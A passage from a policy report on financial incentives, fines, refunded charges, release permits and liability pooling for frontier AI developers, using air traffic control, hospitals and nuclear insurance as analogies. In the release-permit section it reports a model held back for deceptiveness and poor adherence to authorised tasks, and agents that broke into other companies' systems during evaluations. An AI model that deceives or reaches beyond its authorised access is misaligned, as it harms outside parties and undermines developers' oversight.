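Neither reason has been tested in air traffic control, because nobody there has paid for safety. Hospitals and building sites offer some evidence.

### Hospitals that lose money for harming patients

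Since October 2014, Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people, has scored hospitals on harm to patients in their care, such as infections from catheters and complications after surgery. The worst-scoring quarter of hospitals lose 1% of their Medicare payments for the year. There is no dead band or sliding scale, so almost identical hospitals on either side of the cutoff are treated differently by the full 1%.

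*Changes in hospital safety following penalties in the US Hospital Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Sankaran, Sukul, Nuliyalu and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 15 million hospital stays and compared hospitals on either side of that cutoff, where the penalty was the main difference between them. Penalised hospitals had about 2.7 hospital-acquired conditions per 1,000 stays. The estimated effect of the penalty was −0.16 per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.53 to +0.20. Deaths and readmissions within 30 days did not clearly change either. The interval includes a fall of about a fifth, so the penalty may have helped, but the study found no convincing evidence that it did.

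That design compares penalised hospitals with hospitals that narrowly avoided the penalty, so it would miss any improvement in safety that the threat of a penalty caused at all of them. *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program Is Not Associated With Additional Patient Safety Improvement* (Sheetz, Dimick, Englesbe and Ryan, 2019) looked for such a general effect in clinical records of surgical patients in Michigan. Complications fell from about 133 to 122 per 1,000 patients after the programme began. But the complications that Medicare did not penalise fell by more than the ones it did, so the penalty is unlikely to be the cause.

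The programme also seems to punish the wrong hospitals. Rajaram, Chung, Kinnier and colleagues, in *Hospital Characteristics Associated With Penalties in the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (2015), rated hospitals on an eight-point summary of quality. Medicare had penalised 67% of those with the top score and 13% of those with the lowest. Good hospitals may treat sicker patients, and they probably look harder for infections and find more of them. An AI developer that examines its agents closely would likewise find more faults and risk being penalised for them.

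Hospitals can also change their records instead of improving care. Medicare does not hold a hospital responsible for an infection that the patient already had on arrival. Bastani, Goh and Bayati, in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs* (2019), compared states with stricter and looser reporting rules. They estimated that about 10,000 of the 60,000 infections a year that hospitals billed as present on arrival had started in the hospital.

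### Bonuses for working without injuries

Some employers pay workers a bonus if their crew goes a certain time without a recorded injury. A worker who reports a broken finger may cost the whole crew its bonus.

The consortium that built part of the new San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge ran such a scheme. In *San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge Worker Safety* (2006), the California State Auditor found that the consortium's reported injury rate was about a quarter of the rate on similar projects and that some injuries might have gone unrecorded. The state's workplace safety agency then cited the consortium for failing to record 13 injuries and illnesses. *"Cooking the Books"* (2007), by Garrett Brown and Jordan Barab, blamed both the bonuses and the disciplining of workers who reported injuries.

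Evidence from one bridge cannot separate those two causes. Lipscomb, Nolan, Patterson and colleagues came closer in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (2013), an anonymous survey of 1,020 apprentices. Fewer than half said injuries at their workplace were reported all or most of the time. Regular reporting was about 50% less common where employers disciplined injured workers, but had little connection with bonus schemes.

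So the evidence that punishment silences people is stronger than the evidence that bonuses do, which supports just culture more than a ban on all payment for safety. The hospital results suggest a different problem, that Medicare based payments on numbers the hospitals themselves produced. A regulator that didn't base payments on such numbers would avoid much of the trouble in both cases.

### Work that no test measures

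Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained another danger in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an agent divides effort between several tasks for a principal, such as an employer or a regulator, who can measure the results of only some of them. In the standard example, a school pays teachers for test scores, so they spend more time on the test and less on things tests don't measure, such as curiosity.

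In the simplest version, only the agent's total effort is tiring, and the agent will do a reasonable amount of work without extra pay. Suppose the principal pays a bonus b for each unit of effort on the measured task:

gain from one more hour on the measured task = b

gain from one more hour on the unmeasured task = 0

If b is zero, the agent doesn't mind how the hours are divided and can follow the principal's wishes, but with any b above zero, the agent spends every hour on the measured task. When the unmeasured task is essential, it is therefore best to pay no bonus.

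Suppose the invented developer has 100 safety researchers. Sixty improve the safeguards that the regulator tests, and forty look for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The regulator starts to pay €2 million for each point on the safeguard test. If every ten researchers who switch to safeguard work add five points, the company earns €10 million for each group of ten it moves. The regulator sees the scores improve but can't see which dangers those researchers would have found.

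In practice, the two tasks may help each other, for example if understanding new dangers leads to better safeguards. Less effort would then move away from the unmeasured work. Many researchers also care about that work for its own sake.

Holmström and Milgrom's model seems to support Europe's decision to attach no financial incentive to safety, but only if the incentives for other tasks are also weak. A provider keeps every euro it saves on most of its determined costs, which is a far stronger incentive than the one for reducing delay. Under the model, that should draw effort away from safety, and the certificate has to prevent this.

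For AI developers, the model supports the opposite conclusion. The market already pays them heavily for capability and speed, and a regulator cannot stop those payments. If b is large for speed and zero for safety, the agent in the model works only on speed. Paying for safety with an imperfect measure can then be better than not paying for it, as long as the regulator also protects the work it cannot measure. It could do that through the management grade, for example by requiring evidence of a well-staffed search for unknown dangers before a developer can reach level D.

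### Where the money could come from

European authorities can reward an air navigation provider without a budget by letting it charge a higher unit rate, because airlines have no other provider. An AI developer has no regulated price, and if it raised its own, some customers would leave, so a reward would have to come from taxpayers or the developer's rivals. A reward of 2% of revenue would be €200 million for the invented developer, which would be hard to justify giving to a rich company for avoiding harm to people.

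Penalties are easier, but a price cut would be the wrong way to impose them. In air navigation, the discount goes to the airlines that suffer the delays. Patients of a hospital whose network goes down would gain nothing from cheaper AI.

The main substitutes differ greatly in size. These amounts are for the invented developer, which has revenue of €10 billion a year. The last three rows use invented terms.

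| Instrument | Amount | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fine under the EU AI Act | Up to €300 million | 3% |
| Fine in California | Up to $1 million per violation | About 0.01% |
| Fine in New York | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | About 0.01% to 0.03% |
| Refunded charge | €32 million gained or €8 million lost | 0.3% or 0.1% |
| Deposit | €500 million at stake | 5% |
| One-month block on a new model | About €170 million in sales | 1.7% |

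### Fines

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act (2024) has allowed the Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented developer, the maximum fine is €300 million, or about eleven days of turnover.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which the invented developer earns in less than an hour. New York's legislature first passed caps of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million in the RAISE Act (2025), which takes effect in January 2027.

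A fine deters only if the expected cost of breaking the rule exceeds the gain. The invented developer would lose €40 million by doing some valuable safety work, or €190 million if the work also delayed a model. Suppose the law required the work:

expected fine = chance of being caught × size of the fine

At the EU's maximum penalty of €300 million, the chance of detection has to be above 13% in the first case and above 63% in the second. At California's maximum, even certain detection would not be enough. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the chance of detection would have to be higher than these figures.

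These fines punish a broken duty, such as failing to report a serious incident, rather than a bad result. California also fines a developer that does not follow its own published safety framework. This resembles a performance plan, in which a provider commits to measures that it must then carry out. It also has the same problem of easy targets, because a developer can lower its risk of a fine by promising less.

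Fines work best against concealment. Suppose reporting an incident would cost the invented developer €5 million in lost business, while hiding it would bring a €300 million fine if discovered. Reporting is then cheaper on average once the chance of discovery exceeds 1.7%. Outsiders do sometimes discover what a company has hidden, as they did with the agents on the German wiki. If fines were capped at $1 million, a developer that considered only money would always hide the incident. A regulator should therefore impose large fines for hiding incidents and attach no money to the number reported.

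### A charge that goes back to the industry

Sweden found a way to reward good performers without using public money. Since 1992 it has charged large boilers and turbines for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emit. The rate was 40 kronor at the start and rose to 50 in 2008. The state returns almost all the money to the same plants, in proportion to the energy they produce:

net payment = charge × (own emissions − own energy × average emissions per unit of energy)

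In effect, plants that are dirtier than average pay those that are cleaner. Because the industry as a whole loses almost nothing, the government could set a high charge without driving production abroad.

The share of plants with technology to reduce these emissions rose from 7% in 1992 to 62% in 1993, according to the OECD's *Taxation, Innovation and the Environment* (2010). By 2000, average emissions per unit of energy were about 40% lower than in 1992. Local permits also limited emissions, so the charge does not account for all of the reduction, but such rapid adoption of the technology is hard to explain without the charge.

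Measurement was much better than in the hospital programme because instruments in the plants measured emissions continuously. A plant without instruments paid for an assumed level of emissions above what most plants really emitted, so owners had good reason to install instruments. The charge also fell on the harmful substance itself rather than on reports about it.

A regulator could copy this by having outsiders test developers' safeguards. Suppose five developers with equal revenue each face 1,000 standard attacks and pay €2 million for each attack that succeeds. The regulator then divides the money among the five in proportion to revenue.

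| | Successful attacks | Charge | Refund | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented developer | 20 | €40 million | €72 million | €32 million gained |
| Each of four rivals | 40 | €80 million | €72 million | €8 million lost |

A developer that refused the test would pay as if 200 attacks had succeeded, in the same way as a Swedish plant without instruments.

With only five firms, the refund weakens the incentive. If the invented developer stops one more attack, it saves €2 million in charges, but the pool shrinks by the same amount. Its refund therefore falls by €0.4 million, and it keeps €1.6 million. The regulator could correct this by raising the charge to €2.5 million. In Sweden, which had nearly 200 plants at the start, a plant's effect on its own refund was usually tiny.

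The charge is as open to collusion as a ranking, because five developers that all allow 40 successes pay nothing on balance. The regulator could address this by adapting the European rule for shared plans, under which nobody earns a reward unless the whole block does well. It could pay refunds only if the industry's average is below a fixed number, say 30 successes. If all five stayed at 40, each would then lose its full €80 million.

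The charge would still shift developers' effort toward the test and away from dangers it does not cover, as multitask incentive theory predicts. Keeping the test's attacks secret and changing them would reduce this shift, but the test would miss new kinds of danger until somebody noticed them.

### Deposits

A developer could also pay first and get its money back later. Under a 1977 federal law, an American coal company posts a bond before it digs, and the authorities release the bond in stages as the company restores the land. If the company abandons the work, the bond helps pay for it.

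The invented developer might deposit €500 million and lose part of it if outside testers found that it had broken a commitment, such as one to keep certain safeguards in place. If its cost of capital is 6% a year, the deposit costs €30 million a year, less any interest the regulator pays. Because the regulator already holds the deposit, it does not have to collect from a company that has run out of cash, as it might with a fine. The same deposit would strain a start-up much more than Google, which is a reason to set it as a share of revenue.

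A deposit suits commitments that somebody can check. It could not cover a catastrophe, whose costs might be many times larger, so those costs are a matter for insurance or pooled liability.

### Permission to release

Time is probably the most valuable thing a regulator could withhold from an AI developer. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and said that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that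 stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI ran the tests and set the standard itself, and it delayed the model and gave up the October sales without a government order. This shows that a leading developer can hold back a model and return to the market within weeks, but not that every developer would, or that OpenAI would if the gap to its rivals were larger.

The cost of a delay depends on how much revenue the new model would bring in. If it would raise the hypothetical developer's revenue by 20%, each month of delay costs about €170 million in sales, and two months cost more than the largest fine for general-purpose models under the AI Act. A developer that fixes the problem quickly loses little. The penalty also applies before anyone comes to harm, whereas the European capacity incentive takes two years to reach the unit rate.

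If developers need permission to release a model, a test that wrongly fails a safe one keeps a useful product from everyone who would have bought it. Developers are also most tempted to train a model for the test under this requirement, because so much money depends on the result. A regulator would need secret tests run by outsiders, as with the refunded charge, and a deadline for its own decision so that it could not block a model by doing nothing.

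A block on sales also does little to change the race, because a developer that cannot sell its new AI model can still use it internally to build the next one. In Gan's model, finishing the race a month sooner is worth about €1.1 billion to the invented developer before it counts the extra danger. A release rule would not cover accidents that happen before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluations. The permission requirement should therefore begin when a developer first lets a new AI model act with access to outside systems, even if no customer has used it yet.

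## Share the risks that the firm does not control

A provider can reduce its delays but has almost no influence over how many aircraft cross its airspace. A war or a recession can remove a tenth of its traffic within weeks, while its costs hardly change. European rules therefore split the effect of unexpected traffic between the provider and the airlines. The rules are stricter about unexpected costs, which a provider can influence more.

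### Traffic risk

Under Article 27 of the European Commission's 2019 regulation, the supervisory authority compares the service units a provider handled in a year with the forecast in its performance plan and divides the difference into three bands.

| Part of the difference from the forecast | Provider bears | Airlines bear |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | All | Nothing |
| From 2% to 10% | 30% | 70% |
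| Beyond 10% | Nothing | All |

Suppose the invented provider handles 850,000 service units instead of the 1 million in its forecast. At €100 a unit, it collects €85 million, which leaves it €15 million short.

| Band | Lost revenue | Provider's share | Airlines' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | €2.0 million | €2.0 million | €0 |
| 2% to 10% | €8.0 million | €2.4 million | €5.6 million |
| 10% to 15% | €5.0 million | €0 | €5.0 million |
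| Total | €15.0 million | €4.4 million | €10.6 million |

Airlines repay the €10.6 million through the unit rate two years later. If the forecast for that year is back to 1 million service units, the rate rises by €10.60, and the A320 that crosses 500 km of the zone pays about €66 more. If traffic falls short of the forecast again, the provider can recover the uncollected part of the €10.6 million in full two years after that.

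The most the provider can lose under the standard bands is:

maximum loss = 2% + 30% × (10% − 2%) = 4.4% of the revenue it expected

If no aircraft flew for a year, the invented provider would lose only €4.4 million, and airlines would owe it €95.6 million. If traffic were instead 15% above the forecast, the provider would keep €4.4 million of the extra revenue and return €10.6 million.

National authorities can change the width of the bands and the 70% share after consulting both sides, but they cannot reduce the provider's maximum exposure below the standard level. The bands do not cover the costs of weather services and public authorities, and airlines carry all the traffic risk on those costs.

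A provider benefits from a low traffic forecast because it keeps part of any revenue from traffic above the forecast. If traffic ran 5% over the forecast, the hypothetical provider would keep €2.9 million of the extra €5 million. The regulation therefore requires plans to use Eurocontrol's forecast instead of the provider's own.

A state can also drop traffic risk sharing for a whole reference period and leave all of that risk with the provider. It can do this only if the provider met the targets for safety, environment and capacity in the previous three years and airlines that operate at least 65% of the flights agree.

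### Cost risk

A provider keeps any savings and pays for any overspending on most of its costs. Article 28 makes exceptions for unforeseen changes.

| Cost that changed | Conditions | If it rose | If it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | Overrun of no more than 5%, with a detailed justification | State may let the provider charge airlines | Provider refunds airlines, unless the authority lets it keep part |
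| Pensions | Cause is a change in law, accounting law or financial markets | State may let the provider charge airlines | Provider refunds airlines |
| Interest on loans | Cause is an unforeseeable change in rates | State may let the provider charge airlines | Provider refunds airlines |
| Taxes and new legal duties | Law changed unforeseeably | State may let the provider charge airlines | Provider refunds airlines |
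| Public authorities' costs | None | State charges airlines | State refunds airlines |

For example, the invented provider spends €106 million in a year instead of €100 million. It gave its controllers a pay rise that cost €3 million, a new pension law cost it €2 million, and a radar programme went €1 million over its €20 million budget. The provider has to absorb the pay rise. The state may let it recover the other €3 million from airlines, but does not have to.

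When pension or interest costs rise for reasons outside the provider's control, the provider can claim for the increase only if it also took "reasonable measures" to manage it. A provider that borrowed everything at variable rates and ignored the risk of a rate rise could therefore lose its claim. The same condition would be useful for AI, because a firm can often limit the damage from an event that it could not have prevented.

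### A provider without protection

The UK's experience shows why traffic needs different treatment from ordinary costs. In July 2001, the British government sold part of NATS, the parent of the en-route provider, to a group of airlines, and a price cap replaced full cost recovery. If traffic fell, NATS could not raise its prices unless the regulator changed its licence, which would take months at best.

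The sale also raised NATS's borrowing from £330 million to £733 million to pay the government, according to the National Audit Office's *The Public Private Partnership for National Air Traffic Services Ltd* (2002). NATS and its regulator both warned that this was too much. Nineteen tests of how the company would cope with bad news reassured the transport department. But every test assumed that traffic would keep growing, even though UK air traffic had suffered three sudden setbacks in the previous 30 years.

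The attacks of 11 September came less than two months after the sale. Over the next six months, en-route revenue was about 14% below forecast. The fall in transatlantic traffic hurt most, because those flights made up 14% of traffic but 43% of revenue, according to the National Audit Office's *Refinancing the Public Private Partnership for National Air Traffic Services* (2004). NATS lost access to its bank loans and at first expected to run out of money by February 2002. It postponed a new control centre in Scotland and paid its suppliers more slowly.

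NATS asked to raise prices by 4% above inflation in 2003, although the cap required them to fall in real terms. The regulator was not convinced at first. FlightGlobal reported in 2002 that the regulator had suggested alternatives before its final decision, including a smaller increase if NATS obtained new equity, and a looser cap if traffic fell below a set floor. NATS and the regulator also disagreed about whether the attacks were an "exceptional circumstance" that entitled NATS to an increase under its licence. They could have agreed on a definition much more easily before the attacks.

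NATS's owners were little help. The airlines were losing money for the same reason as NATS and could not or would not invest more. Getting to a rescue took 18 months and needed something from nearly everyone:

- The government and BAA, the owner of Heathrow, each put in £65 million.
- NATS planned to cut its costs by £170 million over four years, or about a tenth.
- The regulator allowed higher prices, which would cost airlines about £100 million between 2003 and 2010.
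- The banks relaxed their conditions, and NATS later replaced £600 million of bank debt with a bond.

The regulator also introduced automatic traffic risk sharing. NATS would bear half of any revenue lost because traffic was below forecast, but only a fifth of the loss beyond the threshold for a severe crisis. The choice of rule matters a lot for the invented provider with a 15% shortfall.

| Rule | Provider bears | Airlines repay |
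|---|---|---|
| Full cost recovery | €0 | €15 million |
| Price cap alone, as in the UK in 2001 | €15 million | €0 |
| UK rule after the rescue, outside a severe crisis | €7.5 million | €7.5 million |
| Current EU rule | €4.4 million | €10.6 million |

The National Audit Office advised departments to consider automatic risk sharing whenever they regulate the prices of a business that needs heavy investment and is exposed to international shocks. It found no sign that serious near misses had become more common since the sale, although there were too few each year to draw firm conclusions.

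### The pandemic

COVID-19 raised the opposite danger, that a rule could protect providers at the expense of customers who were themselves in trouble. If the invented provider's traffic had halved in both 2020 and 2021, the standard bands would have limited its loss to €4.4 million a year. Airlines would have owed it €45.6 million for each of those years, payable from 2022, when many of them were still recovering. According to EUROCONTROL, service units in 2021 were still 46.2% below their 2019 level.

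*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1627* (2020) changed the rules for that period. States had to rewrite their performance plans with new traffic forecasts, and the Commission treated 2020 and 2021 as a single period. The new cost targets had to take account of what providers had actually spent, so a provider could not simply claim its old budget. States would spread the difference between the old and new charges over five years, or up to seven if five would raise unit rates too much.

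Suppose the invented provider collected €100 million over the two years instead of €200 million, and its new plan allowed it €190 million because it had cut some spending. Airlines would owe it €90 million. Spreading that over five years would add €18 million a year, or €18 per service unit once traffic is back to 1 million units a year. Spreading it over seven years would add about €13 per unit.

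Airlines still disliked paying. A4E (2021), an association of European airlines, put the providers' revenue shortfall at €5.4 billion and wanted governments to cover it with EU recovery funds.

Britain had left the EU scheme but had similar rules. According to NATS's *Results for the year ended 31 March 2021*, the flights it handled fell from 2.48 million to 0.66 million. Its revenue, including the amounts it expected to recover later, fell only from £892 million to £823 million. But the expected recovery was not cash, and NATS used up £163 million of cash during the year and arranged an emergency loan facility of £380 million.

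The UK Civil Aviation Authority proposed switching off the automatic calculation for 2022 so that charges would not jump. In its later price control decision, it let the provider recover lost pandemic revenue over ten years. UK and EU regulators kept the promise to providers but spread the repayment over a much longer period than originally intended. The EU's 2024 regulation now includes a power to suspend or adapt the scheme in a crisis.

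### Customers who cannot leave

Traffic risk sharing works because airlines can't avoid paying later. An airline that wants to fly over France must use the French provider, whatever the unit rate. Some airlines fly around expensive airspace, but most flights have no cheap detour. If an airline does not pay, the European Commission's rules let states refuse it service or detain its aircraft. Even an airline founded in 2022 had to help repay losses from 2020.

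This is also why lenders will finance a provider through a slump. They can be fairly sure that the money will arrive two years later, because the law requires captive customers to pay it.

### The same bands for an AI developer

The invented developer has no determined costs, so the nearest equivalent is its revenue forecast of €10 billion. If demand were 15% lower than forecast, its revenue would be €8.5 billion. Under the European bands, it would bear €440 million of the shortfall, and its customers would owe €1.06 billion two years later. To collect this, the developer would have to raise its prices by 10.6% if the forecast for that year were again €10 billion.

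An airline would have to pay such an increase, but the developer's customers could move to a rival that had no bad year to recover. The surcharge raises more money only if enough of them stay:

break-even loss of customers = 1 − (1 ÷ 1.106) = 9.6% of sales

If customers who account for 20% of sales leave, the developer takes in 0.8 × €11.06 billion = €8.85 billion, which is €1.15 billion less than if it had never added the surcharge. Under the European rules, it could then charge about €1.77 billion to cover the new shortfall and the uncollected part of the surcharge. With sales now 20% lower, the remaining customers would face a surcharge of 22%, and more would leave.

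A government could stop this spiral by making every developer add the same surcharge. But customers could still switch to open-weight models that they run themselves, and everyone else would pay more to protect AI companies from weak sales, which would do nothing for safety. The surcharge would also need a trustworthy forecast of demand for each developer's models, and no body like Eurocontrol produces one.

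There is little reason to protect a developer's revenue anyway. If a country's only en-route provider runs out of money, aircraft may have to stay on the ground. If one of several AI developers fails, its customers suffer some disruption but can switch to another, and its investors took the risk knowingly.

### What is outside a developer's control

The case for sharing risk is stronger for safety results. A regulator that ties money to those results will sometimes penalise a developer for events it did not cause. However, some events only appear to be outside the developer's control.

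| Event | Outside the developer's control? | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases an open-weight model that helps attackers | Yes | Strengthen its own safeguards against attackers who use it |
| Somebody publishes a new way around safeguards | Yes, at first | Watch for new methods and fix the weakness quickly |
| Demand doubles, and incidents rise with it | Largely | Limit new customers until monitoring catches up |
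| A customer misuses the developer's model | Only partly | Build safeguards, monitor use and close accounts |
| An agent does something unexpected in a test | No | Restrict what the agent can reach |
| People remove the safeguards from the developer's own open-weight model | Not after release | Decide whether to release the weights |
| A rival is about to release a stronger model | The rival's timing is, but the response is not | Keep to its own testing schedule |

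Rivals' releases matter because abilities spread quickly. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects an ability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly 12 months. Even if the invented developer is careful, attackers may soon get similar help from another developer's model, and a regulator should not count the resulting harm against the invented developer.

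Ball would also protect developers from some lawsuits over customer misuse. A developer could choose to be certified by a private body that the government authorises and oversees. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse could not sue the developer under tort law, the law of compensation for harm. This would give developers more certainty and a reason to accept outside checks. But Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests and resisting attacks on safeguards among the jobs for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. If a customer attacked a hospital, its patients would be left to sue the attacker, who may be abroad or impossible to find. The certificate would have to be demanding enough to replace the threat of their lawsuits.

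New attack methods are easier to handle. The regulator could leave a new method out of a developer's results for, say, 14 days after publication, then count every successful attack that uses it. As with pensions in the European rules, the developer would not be penalized for failing to foresee the change, but would still be held responsible for responding slowly.

Comparing developers can also remove the effect of shared bad luck without anyone deciding who was to blame. Suppose developers pay a refunded charge of €2 million for each successful attack, and a new method lets 40 more attacks succeed against each of five equal developers. Each pays €80 million more, the refund pool grows by €400 million, and each gets €80 million back. If the method works only on the invented developer's model, that developer pays €80 million more and gets only €16 million back. That is reasonable, since its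 four rivals resisted the same attack.

### Why sharing weakens care

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Traffic risk sharing mostly avoids it because a provider has little influence over how much people fly, but an AI developer's own work changes the size of a safety loss.

Take the €100 million of safety work that would prevent €400 million of expected harm, and suppose the law now made the invented developer liable for all of that harm. If it thinks only of money, it does the work when:

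share of the harm it bears × harm prevented > cost of the work

Safety work that costs €100 million and prevents €400 million of harm therefore saves the developer money only if it bears more than 25% of that harm. At the 30% share in the middle European band, the developer would save €120 million, so it would do the work. Beyond the 10% band, it would bear none of the harm and have no saving to justify the work. The rule sensibly protects an air navigation provider from the effects of a pandemic, but it would remove a developer's financial reason to prevent its worst accidents.

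### Insurance

Private firms usually share risk through insurance, which has the same problem. If the hypothetical developer paid a fixed premium and the insurer covered every accident, the developer would gain nothing from the safety work. An insurer can restore the incentive by charging careful clients less. If the insurer can observe half of the improvement and cuts the premium by €200 million, the work becomes worthwhile again.

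Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gives another reason why insurance would improve on liability alone. The developers that move fastest may well be those that most underestimate the danger, so a distant threat of lawsuits would affect them least. A premium is a definite cost every year. Trout would therefore make insurance compulsory.

Nuclear power is the most relevant example of insuring rare disasters. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurers work hard to price the risk of each reactor site and appear to do it well for the losses they cover. But policy limits protect them from catastrophic losses. An insurer whose loss is capped at $500 million has a financial reason to make accidents rarer, and none to keep a $1 billion accident from growing into a $100 billion one.

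Insurers would also find AI risk harder to price than nuclear risk. They can study a reactor's pipes, pumps and cooling systems, but Ball points out that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. A few dozen firm-years without a catastrophe would not help insurers much in estimating the risk.

### How the American nuclear industry shares liability

American utilities did not want to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which combines private insurance with a promise by all reactor owners to pay for each other's accidents.

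The owner of a reactor must accept all liability to the public for a nuclear accident. After a severe release of radiation, it also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that the owner was careless. Compensation comes in layers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
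| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158.0 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners | About $0.8 billion |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

About $16.3 billion in total is available for claims from a US nuclear accident before Congress steps in. Private insurers will sell at most $500 million of cover for one site. The premium for that cover averaged about $1.5 million per site in 2025, or 0.3% of the cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

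Reactor owners pay into the pool only after an accident has used up the site's insurance, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so paying the maximum would take almost seven years. Like European traffic risk sharing, the arrangement collects money after a shock and spreads the payments over time. It also depends on similar conditions, because a reactor owner needs a licence and cannot move its plant abroad to avoid paying.

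The pool has never been used to pay for an accident. In the largest accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar accident at an American site would be limited to $47.8 billion, about half that amount. Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call this limit a subsidy, because reactor owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the act guarantees victims money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or not as quickly.

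### Peer pressure in the pool

Because every owner pays an equal amount per reactor, the owner that causes an accident pays only about 1% of the pool's cost for each reactor it has. This gives owners little financial reason to be careful, so the industry relies on licensing and inspection.

The industry does much of that inspection itself. A mutual insurer owned by the nuclear utilities requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout describes how one utility ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer.

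American utilities could be this open because most had their own territories and did not compete for customers. AI developers would be inspecting rivals whose methods are worth billions, so an insurer or an independent body that kept each developer's secrets would have to do the institute's job.

### Copying the pool for AI

Several writers have suggested nuclear liability as a model for frontier AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, though it accepts that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. Trout makes the most detailed proposal of the four:

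- Developers would be liable for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses.
- Victims would not have to prove carelessness.
- Only the developer would be liable, and not its customers or suppliers.
- The law would cap the liability, and developers would have to insure it.

Trout points out that bankruptcy already caps what any firm pays, so a legal cap on liability may invite less carelessness than it seems to. Victims are better off with a legal cap than without one if the cap is well above what the firm could pay by itself and the firm has to insure up to that level.

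An accident would be harder to define for AI than for nuclear power. Radiation can be measured and traced to a reactor, but an attacker might use two developers' models and a textbook to plan one attack. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity should have. Trout suggests criteria such as the size of the loss, the type of technical failure and whether the event affected critical infrastructure.

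A pool of five developers would also be much weaker than one of 95 reactors. To raise €15 billion, each developer would have to promise €3 billion, or 30% of the invented developer's yearly revenue. Spread over seven years, as in the nuclear industry, that is about €430 million a year, which the company could probably manage. But with equal shares, the developer that caused the accident would pay only 20% of the pool's cost, so the safety work in the earlier example would cost it €100 million and save it only €80 million. The regulator could fix this by making the developer responsible for an accident pay a larger share, for example 40%, and splitting the rest among the others.

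The members might also all run short of money at once. When NATS needed money in 2001, its airline shareholders were short of it for the same reason. An AI catastrophe could frighten away every developer's customers and investors, and in Gan's model of the race it destroys the value of all the firms. A promise to pay later would then be worth little, so the pool should hold at least some money in advance. Developers in other countries might also refuse to join. The United States can bill the owner of a reactor in Ohio more easily than anyone could make a Chinese company pay for harm done with its open-weight models.

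The Paris Convention on nuclear liability is an international precedent for adding public money. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, private insurance provides at least €700 million, national funds at least another €500 million and the member countries together at least €300 million. But these minimums total only €1.5 billion.

### Harms larger than a firm's assets

Liability gives a firm a reason to prevent only the losses it could pay for. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when it has too little money to pay what a court could order.

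Suppose the invented developer could pay at most €20 billion before going bankrupt, and its models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a €200 billion catastrophe. Extra precautions costing €50 million a year would halve that chance:

expected harm prevented = 0.05% × €200 billion = €100 million a year

expected saving for the developer = 0.05% × €20 billion = €10 million a year

The precautions bring society benefits worth twice what they cost, but the developer gains only a fifth of what it spends on them. Compulsory insurance with accurate premiums would make them worthwhile for the developer if the cover exceeded €100 billion, because they would then reduce its premium by more than the €50 million they cost.

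No insurance market offers anything close to €100 billion of cover, which is around 200 times what private insurers will provide for an American reactor site and about six times the whole Price-Anderson total. Trout mentions $200 billion as a level above which raising the cap would probably make developers less active but not more careful. He envisages government reinsurance or indemnities for risks that private insurers cannot carry.

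If taxpayers fund the top layer of cover, the moral hazard returns, because developers could ignore any loss the government had promised to pay for. The government could base the price of the guarantee on outside tests of each developer's safeguards, and refuse it to developers that fail. But money can do little for the victims of an engineered pandemic, even if it can compensate a hospital for cancelled operations. No developer or insurer could pay for harm on that scale, so the regulator has to rely on requiring permission before release.

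## Check the figures, enforce and revise

Charges, refunds and release permits all depend on figures that one party must produce and another must check. In Europe, the checkers often work for the government that owns the air navigation provider. EU law tries to make up for this with data from outside the provider, published reports and an independent advisory panel.

### Where the figures come from

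Article 36 of the European Commission's 2019 charging regulation requires supervisory authorities, providers and airports to send the Commission data free of charge. The same requirement applies to Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow as the Network Manager, and to airlines with more than 35,000 flights a year in European airspace. Each sender must check its own data and explain those checks if the Commission asks.

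| Performance area | Who produces the figure | Who can check it |
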